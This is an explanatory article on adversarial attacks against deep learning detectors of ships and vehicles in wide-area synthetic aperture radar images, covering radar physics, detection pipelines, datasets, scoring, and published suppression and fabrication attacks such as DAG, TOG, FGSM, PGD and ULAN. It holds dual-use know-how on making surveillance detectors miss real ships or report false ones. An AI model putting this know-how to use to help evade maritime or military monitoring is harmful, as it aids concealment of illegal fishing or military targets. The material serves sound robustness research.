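# Adversarial attacks on deep learning detectors of ships and vehicles in wide-area radar images

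## What does a radar ship or vehicle detector do with a wide scene?

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is radar on a moving platform, usually a satellite or an aircraft, that combines many echoes into a detailed image of the sea or the ground. It sends out its own microwaves, so it works at night and through cloud. Coast guards and fisheries monitors search SAR images for ships, and armed forces search them for ships and vehicles. There are far too many images for people to search by eye, so neural networks now do much of the searching. An adversarial attack on such a network is a deliberate manipulation that makes its output wrong. A suppression attack makes the detector miss a real target, and a fabrication attack makes it report a target that does not exist.

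Much of the civilian work concerns "dark" vessels, which do not broadcast their identity and position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). In *xView3-SAR*, Paolo, Lin and colleagues (2022) estimate that illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing makes up more than 20 percent of the world's catch, and note that the fleets behind the largest recent offences mostly did not use AIS. Their images come from Sentinel-1, a pair of European radar satellites whose archive anyone may download. A full image, or scene, averages about 29,400 by 24,400 pixels, or about 717 million in total (one passage of the paper gives the second figure as 22,400). The boxes around all the labelled objects cover 0.005 percent of the pixels.

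What an attacker might be able to change depends on how a satellite radar image is formed and then processed into a list of ships.

### From echoes to pixels

The radar points sideways from its flight path. It sends a pulse and times the echoes, and because later echoes come from ground farther away, the timing sorts the scene by distance. Sorting it along the flight path is harder. An antenna of length $L$ that sends waves of length $\lambda$ spreads its beam over an angle of roughly $\lambda/L$, so at distance $R$ the beam covers a strip about $R\lambda/L$ wide. As the University of Zurich's *Theory of Synthetic Aperture Radar* explains, the radar cannot separate two objects at the same distance while both lie inside the beam. With 5-centimetre waves, a 10-metre antenna and a distance of 800 kilometres, the strip is 4 kilometres wide, which is too wide to be useful for finding ships.

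The satellite can use its motion to see finer detail. It sends pulses rapidly as it travels, so every object returns many echoes, each received at a slightly different antenna position. A processor aligns these echoes and adds them up as if a single antenna as long as that stretch of the orbit had received them. This "synthetic" antenna reduces the 4 kilometres to tens of metres, or to about a metre in the finest modes.

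A pixel is bright when its patch of surface sends a lot of energy back toward the antenna. Calm water reflects the pulse away from the radar, so by NASA's rule of thumb it looks black, while rough surfaces scatter the pulse in all directions and look brighter. The strongest returns come from corners. A pulse can strike the water, bounce onto the side of a ship and return to the radar, and *A SAR Dataset of Ship Detection for Deep Learning under Complex Backgrounds* (Wang, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives this double reflection as the main reason ships look bright. Buildings, harbour walls and tree trunks also form corners, which makes detection harder. Echoes from everything other than the targets are called clutter. Over the sea, clutter grows with the wind, which roughens the surface and reduces the contrast between ship and water.

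Polarisation, the orientation of the radar waves, helps somewhat in distinguishing ships from the sea. Sentinel-1 sends vertically polarised waves and records the vertical and horizontal parts of the echo as two images. A flat sea returns little horizontal echo, so ships usually stand out better in the horizontal image, while the vertical image shows more of the sea surface.

SAR images also look grainy, even where the surface is uniform. This grain, called speckle, appears because each patch of the surface holds many small reflectors whose echoes arrive slightly out of step, so they add up in one patch and partly cancel in the next. Averaging several looks at the same ground can smooth the speckle, but it makes the resolution coarser, according to NASA's catalogue entry for the Sentinel-1 product.

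"Resolution" is used for two different lengths, the size of the resolution cell and the pixel spacing. The resolution cell is the smallest patch of ground whose echoes the radar can separate from its neighbours'. Pixel spacing is the distance on the ground from one pixel to the next, and processing can make it finer than the cell. For the Sentinel-1 product that ship detection mostly relies on, the European Space Agency (ESA) gives a resolution of 20 by 22 metres and a pixel spacing of 10 by 10 metres, so one cell covers more than four pixels. Even good tutorials confuse the two; Alaska Satellite Facility's *Introduction to SAR*, for example, puts the resolution at roughly 10 metres. The difference matters a lot for attacks because a program can set neighbouring pixels independently and a real object on the water cannot.

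An object smaller than a cell may still appear if it reflects strongly enough, but only as a bright blob that doesn't show the object's shape. Most of the vessels in Paolo and colleagues' data are shorter than 40 metres, so they are at most two cells long.

### The classical test

Before neural networks, and often still alongside them, ship detection meant CFAR, for "constant false alarm rate". A CFAR detector compares each pixel with its own surroundings and flags it if

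$$x > \mu_b + k\,\sigma_b$$

where $x$ is the brightness of the pixel under test, $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of the background pixels around it, and $k$ is a multiplier that follows from the false alarm rate the operator will accept. If the surrounding sea has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and $k$ is 5, then only pixels above 200 count. The program afterwards merges neighbouring flagged pixels into targets. Because mean and deviation come from the neighbourhood, the threshold rises in rough water and falls in calm water, and the false alarm rate stays (in theory) the same.

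A large scene needs a high $k$ to limit false detections. If the clutter followed a bell curve, a $k$ of about 4.75 would let through one background pixel in a million, which still leaves some 700 false pixels in an average xView3 scene. Real clutter follows the bell curve poorly, so practitioners fit other distributions. Paolo and colleagues give two reasons for moving to neural networks. The statistics change from image to image, and CFAR yields only a position, so estimating a ship's length or type takes a second program. They still used CFAR to generate the initial detections for the automated labels in their own dataset, which a neural network then filtered for noise.

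### The chain around the network

A neural detector processes a wide scene in pieces, with ordinary image processing steps before and after the detector. Every step can change an attack's effect.

The first step turns raw data into calibrated brightness values and places them on a map. For ships, the software then masks the land by discarding every pixel that a coastline map or a segmentation program classifies as land, which removes most of the buildings that look like ships. Masking takes time, and it works worst where ships lie closest to shore. Wang and colleagues tried to do without it by training detectors on images with harbours and islands in the background. They tested the weakest of these detectors, with no mask, on one new scene from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3. It found almost all the ships except those moored side by side in the harbour, and it did not mistake bright buildings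 for ships. But one scene is weak evidence, and in the international competition that accompanied xView3-SAR, all the models performed poorly near the coast. The winner's F1 score, which balances missed targets against false ones on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.77 overall and 0.53 within two kilometres of the shore. A vehicle detector cannot mask the land, because its targets are there, among fields, trees and buildings.

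The software then cuts the scene into tiles, because detection networks usually work on images a few hundred pixels wide. *LS-SSDD-v1.0* (Zhang, Zhang, Ke and colleagues, 2020) divides scenes of 24,000 by 16,000 pixels into tiles of 800 by 800, or 600 tiles per scene. If the tiles don't overlap, some ships will be cut in two. Overlap prevents this, but if each tile overlaps the next by half, the same scene needs 2,301 tiles, and a ship away from the scene's edge can appear in four of them.

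Within a tile, the network proposes far more candidate boxes than there are ships. Each box is a rectangle with a confidence score. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first picks out regions that might contain an object of any kind, resizes them to a common shape, and then classifies each one and adjusts its borders. One-stage detectors such as SSD, YOLO and RetinaNet score a fixed grid of boxes in a single pass.

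Both designs have trouble detecting small ships. A network's internal maps halve in size repeatedly as an image passes through its layers, so a ship 35 pixels long spans only about two map cells after four halvings. Wang and colleagues removed three of SSD's deepest layers, whose maps were 1/64 of the input size or smaller. Accuracy barely changed (from 88.32 to 88.26 in one version), evidently because those layers held little information about the ships.

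A detector normally places several candidate boxes on the same ship. Most detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which is unrelated to suppression attacks. The program keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains until none is left. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Three boxes on one ship with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 are reduced to the one that scored 0.9. Two ships berthed hull to hull may also be reduced to one box. Some newer detectors built on the transformer architecture, DETR and its successors, learn to give a single box per object and don't need this step, so attacks that work by disrupting duplicate removal don't apply to them.

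The software then merges the tiles. It shifts each box to its place in the full scene and removes duplicates again, since a ship in an overlap has a box from each tile. Finally, it drops every box whose confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more false detections, such as rocks and wave crests, but also loses more faint ships, so the right setting depends on how serious a missed ship is compared with a wasted patrol. The analyst receives the remaining detections as a list of positions, which can then be matched against AIS. The whole process has to run fairly fast. The xView3 organisers allowed 15 minutes per scene on a computer with one graphics processor, and the winning model needed about 13.

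### The data behind the experiments

Researchers train and test ship detectors on a few public datasets, and whether an experiment involves a wide scene depends on the dataset.

The oldest dataset is SSDD, from 2017. Zhang, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) re-released it in *SAR Ship Detection Dataset (SSDD)* with a close analysis of its contents. It has 1,160 small images with 2,456 ships, taken by three kinds of satellite. The images range from 214 to 668 pixels wide and from 160 to 526 pixels high. Many are 500 pixels wide, and later papers often list the image size as 500 by 500. The average ship measures about 35 by 35 pixels.

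SAR-Ship-Dataset, by Wang and colleagues, has many more images, but smaller ones, with 43,819 images of 256 by 256 pixels cut from Gaofen-3 and Sentinel-1 scenes. Wang and colleagues call these images chips, but "tiles" is a better term. Strictly speaking, a chip is a small crop centred on one known target. These images were cut by sliding a window across larger images in steps of 128 pixels, so a ship may lie anywhere in them.

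| Dataset | Images | Size in pixels | Resolution | Whole scenes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDD | 1,160 | 214–668 by 160–526 | 1 to 15 m | No |
| SAR-Ship-Dataset | 43,819 | 256 by 256 | about 2 to 25 m | No |
| LS-SSDD-v1.0 | 15 | about 24,000 by 16,000 | 5 by 20 m (as stated) | Yes |
| xView3-SAR | 991 | about 29,400 by 24,400 | about 20 m | Yes |

The table lists the resolution of LS-SSDD-v1.0 as 5 by 20 metres, which is the resolution of this Sentinel-1 mode before any looks are averaged. But the dataset's scenes are 250 kilometres wide and about 25,000 pixels across, or 10 metres a pixel, which is the pixel spacing of the averaged product. The actual resolution is therefore probably the 20 by 22 metres that ESA gives for that product.

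The more serious difference is that the earlier datasets leave out images without ships. *LS-SSDD-v1.0* reports that every image in those datasets, including SSDD and SAR-Ship-Dataset, contains at least one ship because the makers discarded the empty ones. A detector trained only on such images has had little training in reporting nothing. The ships also take up more of each image. An average ship covers 1.73 percent of its image in SAR-Ship-Dataset and 0.75 percent in SSDD, but only 0.0001 percent of a scene in LS-SSDD-v1.0.

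The same team measured the effect by training Faster R-CNN with and without tiles of pure background and running both versions on whole scenes. Without the background tiles, 76 percent of the ships it reported were false, and close to shore 91 percent were. With them, the overall share of false reports fell to 26 percent, but the share of real ships it missed rose from 18 to 22 percent. Results from small tiles therefore carry over badly to wide scenes even without an attack. Overall accuracy is also lower on wide scenes. Published detectors score above 95 out of 100 on SSDD, while the best of the 30 detectors the team tried on LS-SSDD-v1.0 scored 75.74. The one that found the most ships still missed about one in five, so any claim that an attack hides ships in a wide scene has to count only the misses beyond that.

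### What counts as an attack, and how to score one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often by so little that a person would not notice, so that a model gives a wrong output. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A SAR Ship Detection Method Based on Adversarial Training*, write the search for one as

$$\max_{\varepsilon \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\varepsilon,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct set of boxes, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\varepsilon$ the change to the image, or perturbation. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct boxes, and $S$ is the set of perturbations small enough to be allowed. The usual solution method repeatedly computes which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, and scales the total perturbation back if it exceeds the limit.

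That computation needs the gradient of the loss, and therefore access to the model's parameters. An attack with this access is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks it and must either send the model many trial images and observe the outputs, or compute the attack on a different model and hope it transfers. An adversarial patch is confined to one region of the image, but the pattern there can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. In all these cases, $\varepsilon$ is a change to numbers in a file, and an object at sea may not be able to make the radar record those numbers.

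Defenders can use the same mathematics. Li and colleagues altered images to improve detectors rather than fool them. After training on the altered images, four detectors raised their average score on SSDD from 89 to 93 out of 100.

That score is mean average precision at 50% overlap (mAP50), the most widely used in the field. It counts a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. This is strict for small ships. If a 10 by 10 pixel box is three pixels to the side of a true box of the same size, the IoU is 70/130, or 0.54, and the box passes. At four pixels, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, and the error counts as both a missed ship and a false detection.

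Suppose a test set of four images with five ships in total, and a detector that returns five boxes. Ranked by confidence, they look like this:

| Confidence | Correct? | Ships found so far | Share of boxes correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1 of 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2 of 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | no | 2 of 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3 of 5 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |

Each of the five ships scores the share of boxes that are correct at the point when the detector finds it, or zero if the detector never does. The average is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.55, so mAP50 is 55. With several kinds of target, mAP50 is the mean of these averages over the kinds, hence the "mean" in its name. The false negative rate, the share of real targets missed, is two in five, or 40 percent. There are two false positives in four images, or 0.5 per image.

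If an attack hides the ship in the first row, the false negative rate rises to 60 percent, mAP50 drops to 33, and false positives don't change. Fabricated detections are harder to interpret because their effect on mAP50 depends on their confidence. If an attack adds a hundred false boxes with a confidence of 0.30, they all rank below the last correct detection, so mAP50 stays at exactly 55 while false positives per image rise to 25.5. If the same boxes have a confidence of 0.99, mAP50 falls below 2, though the detector still finds the same three ships. A drop in mAP50 alone therefore doesn't show whether the attack hid ships or added false detections, and an attack can add many false detections without changing mAP50.

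False positives per image can be a misleading measure because it depends on the size of the image. A rate of one false ship in every ten tiles of 256 by 256 pixels would produce about 1,100 false ships in an average xView3 scene, which has room for nearly 11,000 such tiles.

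## Why is fooling a detector a different problem from fooling a classifier?

A SAR target classifier receives a chip with one ship or vehicle at its centre and picks a label for it from a fixed list. It gives every label $c$ a score $f_c$ and returns the label with the highest score. For a chip $x$ with true label $y$, an attack succeeds if the perturbation $\varepsilon$ lets any wrong label overtake the right one:

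$$\max_{c\neq y} f_c(x+\varepsilon) > f_y(x+\varepsilon)$$

That is one change on one image, and whoever cut the chip has already found the target. A detector searches a whole tile, and often several overlapping tiles, so a suppression attack has more to do. Let $K$ be the set of tiles that contain a particular ship, $B_k$ the candidate boxes in tile $k$ that overlap it enough to count as a detection, $s_b$ the confidence of box $b$, and $\tau$ the threshold below which the software drops a box. The attack hides the ship only if

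$$s_b(x_k+\varepsilon_k) < \tau \quad \text{for all } b \in B_k \text{ and all } k \in K$$

A fabrication attack needs much less. If $E_k$ holds the boxes in tile $k$ that overlap no real target, the analyst's list gains a false ship as soon as

$$s_b(x_k+\varepsilon_k) \ge \tau \quad \text{for some } b \in E_k \text{ in some tile } k$$

The software lists a position if at least one box there survives in at least one tile. An attacker hiding a real ship therefore has to make every box at its position fail in every tile, while an attacker adding a false ship needs only one box to survive in one tile.

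To hide a ship, an attack must lower the score of every box on it below the detection threshold, including boxes that duplicate removal (non-maximum suppression) would normally delete. Suppose a ship has three boxes that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the threshold is 0.5, and an attack cuts only the best score, to 0.1. Non-maximum suppression had deleted the 0.8 box only because the 0.9 box outranked it, so the 0.8 box now survives and the ship is still detected. If the ship appears in four overlapping tiles with three boxes in each, the attack has to lower twelve scores.

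Suppressing a ship is easier than the number of boxes suggests. Boxes on the same ship draw on nearly the same pixels, so a change that lowers one score usually lowers its neighbours' too. Fabricating a ship takes only one box, but it is harder than that suggests, because an attacker generally wants the false ship in a particular place and of a believable size, and few boxes fit. If the operator reports only ships detected in every tile that covers them, the requirements reverse. The attacker then needs to hide a ship in only one tile, but has to make a false ship appear in all of them.

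An attack can also lower a detector's mAP50 score by shifting its boxes, without hiding real targets or creating false ones. A box four pixels off a small ship can fail the metric's overlap test, but four pixels in a Sentinel-1 image is only 40 metres, so a patrol boat sent to the reported position would still find the ship.

### How attacks on photographs handled the extra boxes

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, took on the "all" condition directly. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), treats an image as a set of $N$ targets $t_1,\dots,t_N$, each of which must end up with a wrong label. In classification $N$ is 1, because the only target is the whole image. In detection, the targets are the candidate boxes from the first stage of Faster R-CNN. DAG draws a wrong label $l'_n$ at random for each box, and then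 minimises the lead of the correct label $l_n$, summed over all boxes:

$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_{l_n}(x+\varepsilon,\,t_n)-f_{l'_n}(x+\varepsilon,\,t_n)\right]$$

In each round, the program finds the boxes that the network still labels correctly, computes the pixel change that would weaken those labels together, and changes each pixel by at most half a grey level. It stops when no correct box remains or after 150 rounds. The paper gives the average number of rounds for two of the networks, 47 and 41.

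When an image is altered, Faster R-CNN proposes a new set of boxes, and it may label them correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore loosened the duplicate removal in the first stage, raising the permitted overlap from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of boxes per image from about 300 to about 3,000. With that many, almost any new box lies within a few pixels of one already attacked, and it tends to be mislabelled too. One network's mAP fell from 69.14 to 5.92. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbation, mAP was 68.68, so the damage came from the pattern, not the amount of noise.

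DAG's results are limited evidence about hiding ships, for two reasons. First, DAG is a white-box attack, and it transferred poorly between architectures. A perturbation computed on one Faster R-CNN network lowered the mAP of another, built on a different backbone, only from 69.14 to 66.01. Adding up perturbations from two networks worked better, lowering an unseen detector's mAP from 78.06 to 67.25. Second, DAG chose its wrong labels at random. The photographs show 20 kinds of object, so a box on a dog was usually relabeled as another object, such as a train or a person, and only about one wrong label in 20 was "background". A detector whose only class is "ship" has no other object label, so the attack would have to suppress the detection entirely, and DAG's mAP figures don't show how often it did that.

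Later attacks separated the goals. In Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, the victim is mainly YOLOv3, whose training loss has parts for three kinds of output: objectness, which is the estimated probability $\hat C_i$ that box $i$ contains any object at all, the position and size of the box, and the class. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network to reduce this loss. The attack holds the network fixed and adjusts the image. To make objects vanish, Chow and colleagues set the "correct" answer to an empty list. The position and class terms then drop out, since no box is responsible for an object, and what remains is

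$$L_{\text{vanish}}=-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{S}\log(1-\hat C_i)$$

where $S$ is the number of candidate boxes and $\lambda$ a fixed weight. The sum is smallest when every objectness value is zero, so it is the "all" condition in a form that a computer can minimise. For fabrication they took the detector's own normal output as the reference and pushed the loss up instead of down, which fills the picture with false boxes. For mislabelling they kept the boxes and swapped the classes.

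With changes of at most about 8 grey levels out of 255, the vanishing attack cut YOLOv3's mAP on a standard photo collection from 83.43 to 0.31. Fabrication cut it to 1.41, and the two versions of mislabelling cut it to 4.58 and 1.73. An empty list and a screen full of false boxes therefore get almost the same score. The results also show that "all" was no harder than "any" for this attacker, who could set every pixel freely and had the gradient for every box. The condition matters more when the attacker has less control. When Chow and colleagues used a single vanishing perturbation on every image, YOLOv3's mAP was 14.16. The mAP of another detector, SSD512, was 46.17, compared with 9.90 when the perturbation was tailored to each image.

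Other attacks target other steps of detection. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (2018) describes an attack on the first stage of two-stage detectors, with one loss to lower the confidence of the proposals and another to distort the shape of their boxes. The second stage can't classify an object that the first stage hasn't proposed. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted some two dozen published attacks by the component they target. They found that most target the class confidence, and some of these, such as DPatch, also target the box position. Daedalus, a fabrication attack in their list, targets duplicate removal. It raises the confidence of the boxes and shrinks them until they barely overlap, so the detector no longer treats them as duplicates and keeps them all.

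Attack losses that target box position can look more effective than they are. Dai et al. (2024), in *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, attacked YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 on optical satellite and aerial images, which, like SAR images, have small objects and busy backgrounds. Besides the usual losses for position, class and confidence, they used a term that stretches the long side of each predicted box and shortens the other. In their best case, adding this term reduced the model's remaining accuracy from 3.08 to 0.8 percent. A stretched box fails the overlap test, but it may still sit on the object, which would probably be enough for someone looking for a ship.

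All of these experiments altered image files. A separate dispute, over stop signs, was about whether an attack on a classifier would also work on a detector when the pattern is on a real object. Evtimov and colleagues had made posters and stickers that caused road sign classifiers to misread real signs. Their pipeline cropped the sign from each photograph and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran off-the-shelf versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

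Lu and colleagues conjectured that the altered signs failed against detectors because a detector's boxes never sit exactly on the object. The pattern therefore reaches the labelling step slightly shifted or rescaled, by a different amount each time, whereas a tight crop removes that variation. They did not test this explanation separately. Each YOLO prediction also draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, including some of the surroundings. Lu and colleagues did not call detectors immune, and within six months *ShapeShifter* (2018) presented a physical attack on Faster R-CNN, noting that it had to change the labels of many boxes at different scales. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), YOLO v2 missed altered stop signs in over 85 percent of the frames of a laboratory video. The earlier signs therefore probably failed because they had been optimised against a classifier,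 and patterns made for a detector could work.

### When the victim crops the image differently

Attacks on radar classifiers depend on how the image is cropped. An attacker computes a perturbation for a particular crop of a SAR image. If the operator's software then crops the image a few pixels further along, part of the perturbation falls outside the new crop and the rest is misaligned. Du, Bi and colleagues named this "perturbation offset" and measured it in *ULAN* (2022), a preprint since published in a peer-reviewed version.

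The study that introduced the ULAN (Universal Local Adversarial Network) attack used MSTAR, a collection of small radar images of ten types of Soviet military vehicle published by the US defence research agency DARPA. The researchers cut each image to its central 128 by 128 pixels, took a random 88 by 88 crop from that, and trained six classifiers, which correctly identified between 93 and 99 percent of the vehicles in unaltered test images. They compared ULAN with three attacks that perturb the whole 88 by 88 crop. ULAN perturbs only a 44 by 44 square, a quarter of the area, and places it over the vehicle using a heatmap of the pixels that matter most to a stand-in classifier. All four attacks are universal, meaning that each applies the same pattern to every image.

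Du and colleagues created the offset by putting each attacked crop back into its 128 by 128 image and taking a new random crop from it. The table gives the average share of vehicles that the six classifiers still named correctly.

| Attack | Area perturbed | Accuracy, original crop | Accuracy, new crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULAN | 44 by 44 | 20% | 21% |
| UAN | 88 by 88 | 15% | 38% |
| U-Net generator | 88 by 88 | 19% | 47% |
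| ResNet generator | 88 by 88 | 25% | 48% |

The whole-crop attacks lost much of their effect but not all of it, since accuracy without any attack was about 96 percent. The offset weakened them more when the aim was to make the classifier return one particular wrong label. Their success rate then dropped by 31 to 50 percentage points, depending on the network, compared with 3 to 7 points for ULAN.

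The way the test cropped its images favoured the small square. If the software draws both crops uniformly, they are on average about 14 pixels apart in each direction and share about 71 percent of their area, so an attack covering the whole crop loses over a quarter of its pattern. But every 88-pixel crop of a 128-pixel image contains the central 48 by 48 pixels, so a 44 by 44 square placed over a vehicle near the middle almost always stays intact. In a wide scene, however, a tile border can cut through a ship and any pattern on it.

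More important, ULAN was tested on chip classifiers, which had to assign each chip to one of ten vehicle classes and had no option to label it empty. ULAN succeeds if a classifier labels a T-72 tank a bulldozer, but a detector that drew a box around the same tank would still have found it, whatever the label. The warning about crops does apply to detectors. A perturbation of a whole tile suits one tiling of the scene, and the operator may use another. A pattern that moves with its target should be less affected, though the ULAN experiments did not test this on a detector.

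### Repeated looks and whole scenes

A classifier study scores each chip once. A surveillance operator may see the same ship in several tiles or on several satellite passes, and also searches large areas of water with no ships. Two calculations show how much this matters. They use assumed rates, chosen to be close to the 41.3 percent of ships missed under attack and the 0.043 false detections per clean image that *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) reports for small ship tiles.

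If an attack hides a ship in 40 percent of looks and the looks are independent, two looks will both miss the ship $0.4^2$, or 16 percent, of the time, and three looks will all miss it $0.4^3$, or 6.4 percent, of the time. To keep a ship hidden through three looks 40 percent of the time, the attacker would need a success rate of 74 percent on each look.

Real looks are not fully independent. Overlapping tiles contain the same pixels with the same speckle, and the same network examines them. A second pass brings new speckle and perhaps rougher water, but the ship has the same hull, and a ship that was small and faint the first time will probably be faint again. Suppose the attack always hides a fifth of the ships and hides each of the others in a quarter of looks. One look still leaves an average of 40 percent of the ships hidden, but two looks leave 25 percent and three leave 21. If the attack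 always works on 40 percent of ships and never on the rest, extra looks reveal no more ships. But if a pattern works only from one viewing angle, a look from another angle helps the operator more than multiplying the single-look rates would predict.

Extra looks make fabrication easier if the operator accepts a ship that appears in any one of them. A false ship that succeeds in 40 percent of independent looks has a 78 percent chance of appearing at least once in three. Requiring a ship to appear in two of the three looks reduces that to 35 percent, but the suppression attack then hides real ships in 35 percent of cases instead of 6.4 percent. The operator has to decide which error is worse.

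The number of false alarms grows with the area searched. A scene of 24,000 by 16,000 pixels, the size used in LS-SSDD-v1.0, holds about 5,860 tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. At an assumed rate of 0.04 false alarms per tile, a detector would report about 234 nonexistent ships per scene even without an attack. An analyst would have trouble noticing one fabricated ship among them, which may suit an attacker who wants to waste a patrol's time, but the analyst would also have reason to doubt every report.

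The figure of 234 per scene is an unreliable forecast. If Zhang and colleagues' rate comes from their 100 test images, it rests on about four false boxes, so chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from 0.011 to 0.10 per tile, or 64 to 600 per scene. The rate is also biased because every image in the dataset they used contains a ship. Some false alarms probably come from the ship itself, such as a second box on a long hull or on bright streaks beside it, and that effect would make the rate lower over empty sea. But a detector that has never trained on empty water may find ships in it, as happened in the LS-SSDD-v1.0 experiment. Nobody can tell from tiles that all contain ships which effect is larger.

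### Which measures of success carry over

Researchers test transfer the same way for detectors as for classifiers. They compute the perturbation on one model, apply it to another and record the damage. They can also measure the attack's success rate for both, which for a detector is the share of ships that it found before the attack but missed after it. Researchers must count the missed ships after the software merges the tiles, because a ship missed in one tile may still be detected in the next.

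An attack's success rate per image does not mean the same thing for a detector as for a classifier. A classifier's input is a chip containing one target, so success per image is the same as success per target. Some detector studies in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it removes every detection box from the image. By that standard, an attack that hides each ship independently 40 percent of the time succeeds on about 1 percent of images with five ships, though it hides two of the five on average.

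Average confidence is also a misleading measure of an attack on a detector. Du and colleagues report how far the classifier's confidence in the right label falls, which makes sense for a single score. But a detector can propose several boxes for one ship. If an attack pushed four of five boxes down to 0.05 and left the fifth at 0.8, the average would be 0.2 and the detector would still report the ship, so the highest remaining score is the one to publish.

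The visibility of a perturbation needs to be measured over a fixed area. A 44 by 44 pixel square fills a quarter of an 88 by 88 pixel chip, 3 percent of a 256 by 256 pixel tile and 0.0005 percent of a 24,000 by 16,000 pixel scene. A similarity score averaged over the whole image therefore improves as the image grows, even though the square is just as conspicuous to anyone who looks at the ship.

Fabricating a target has no counterpart in classification, because each chip is cut around a real target. The false positive rate divides false alarms by the number of cases in which an alarm would be false. That number is known for a set of chips but not for open water, where there is no definite number of non-existent ships that a detector correctly left out. Counting false detections avoids this problem, and for wide scenes the most useful figure is the count per square kilometre, with and without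 the attack.

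## How far do perturbations of the whole image degrade ship detection?

The most direct way to attack a ship detector is to change every pixel of the image slightly, in whichever direction makes the output worse. The attacker can work out that direction from the loss that the developers used in training. For ship detection, Li and colleagues write the loss as

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + w\,L_{\text{loc}}$$

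where $L_{\text{cls}}$ grows with errors in what the boxes contain, $L_{\text{loc}}$ grows with errors in where they are, and $w$ sets the balance. Raising $L$ can hide a ship, add a false one or shift a box, and an attacker who only raises the total does not choose which.

### One step, then many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from 2014, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \rho\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

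The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would grow if that pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount $\rho$, the largest change the attacker allows. (Most papers call this limit $\varepsilon$, which here stands for the perturbation itself.)

If a pixel has brightness 100 and the loss depends on it as $L(x) = 5 - (x-103)^2/25$, the loss is 4.64 and its gradient is $-2(100-103)/25 = 0.24$. The gradient is positive, so the attacker brightens the pixel. With $\rho = 2$, the brightness becomes 102 and the loss rises to 4.96. With $\rho = 8$, the brightness becomes 108 and the loss falls to 4.00, lower than before the attack, because the step went past the loss's peak at 103.

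Iteration fixes this. The basic iterative method divides the same allowance into $T$ smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \frac{\rho}{T}\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_i, y)\big)$$

With $\rho = 8$ and four steps of 2, the pixel's value goes to 102, 104, back to 102 and again to 104, where the loss is 4.96. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is similar but usually starts from a random point within the limit and brings any pixel that exceeds the limit back within it. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) describes FGSM as fast but relatively weak and PGD as a standard benchmark for robustness.

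How much the extra steps in an attack matter depends on the model and the data. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) compares these attacks on networks that label what has changed between two images of the same ground. Against one network, FGSM succeeded 75.48 percent of the time on one dataset, and iteration raised that to 98.00 percent. On Landsat images, FGSM succeeded against the same network 18.70 percent of the time, and iteration raised that to 59.01 percent. Random Gaussian noise succeeded less than 0.1 percent of the time on both datasets.

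Random noise is much weaker than an adversarial perturbation because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. The average ship in SSDD has a box of about 35 by 35 pixels, or 1,225 pixels. Suppose a detector computes a score $z$ by adding up those pixels with weights of plus or minus 0.0005, then converts it to a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $z$ is 2, the confidence is 0.88. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 8 grey levels in the harmful direction lowers $z$ by $1{,}225 \times 8 \times 0.0005 = 4.9$, and the confidence falls to 0.05. If the directions are random, $z$ typically changes by only $\sqrt{1{,}225} \times 8 \times 0.0005 = 0.14$, and the confidence stays near 0.87 or 0.89. Real detectors are not linear, but they also add up the small effects of many pixels.

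All of this assumes that the attacker knows the model's parameters and can edit the finished image. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) argues that such an attack is hardly feasible because the attacker would have to break into the SAR system.

### Gao and colleagues' attack on SSDD

The main published test on radar ship images comes from Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SAR Image Ship Target Detection Adversarial Attack and Defence Generalization Research*. They attacked a ship detector on SSDD with their own method, the noise adaptive attack (NAA), and compared it with random noise and four known attacks.

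NAA combines gradients with noise. It first changes the image in the direction that raises the loss, with a step size that adapts to recent gradients. It then draws many patterns of zero-mean Gaussian noise, which keeps the average brightness about the same, and selects the pattern that raises the loss most. It merges the two results and repeats. Gao and colleagues chose Gaussian noise because they consider it close to the noise in real SAR systems. The resemblance is only partial, because their noise is additive and speckle is usually modelled as multiplicative.

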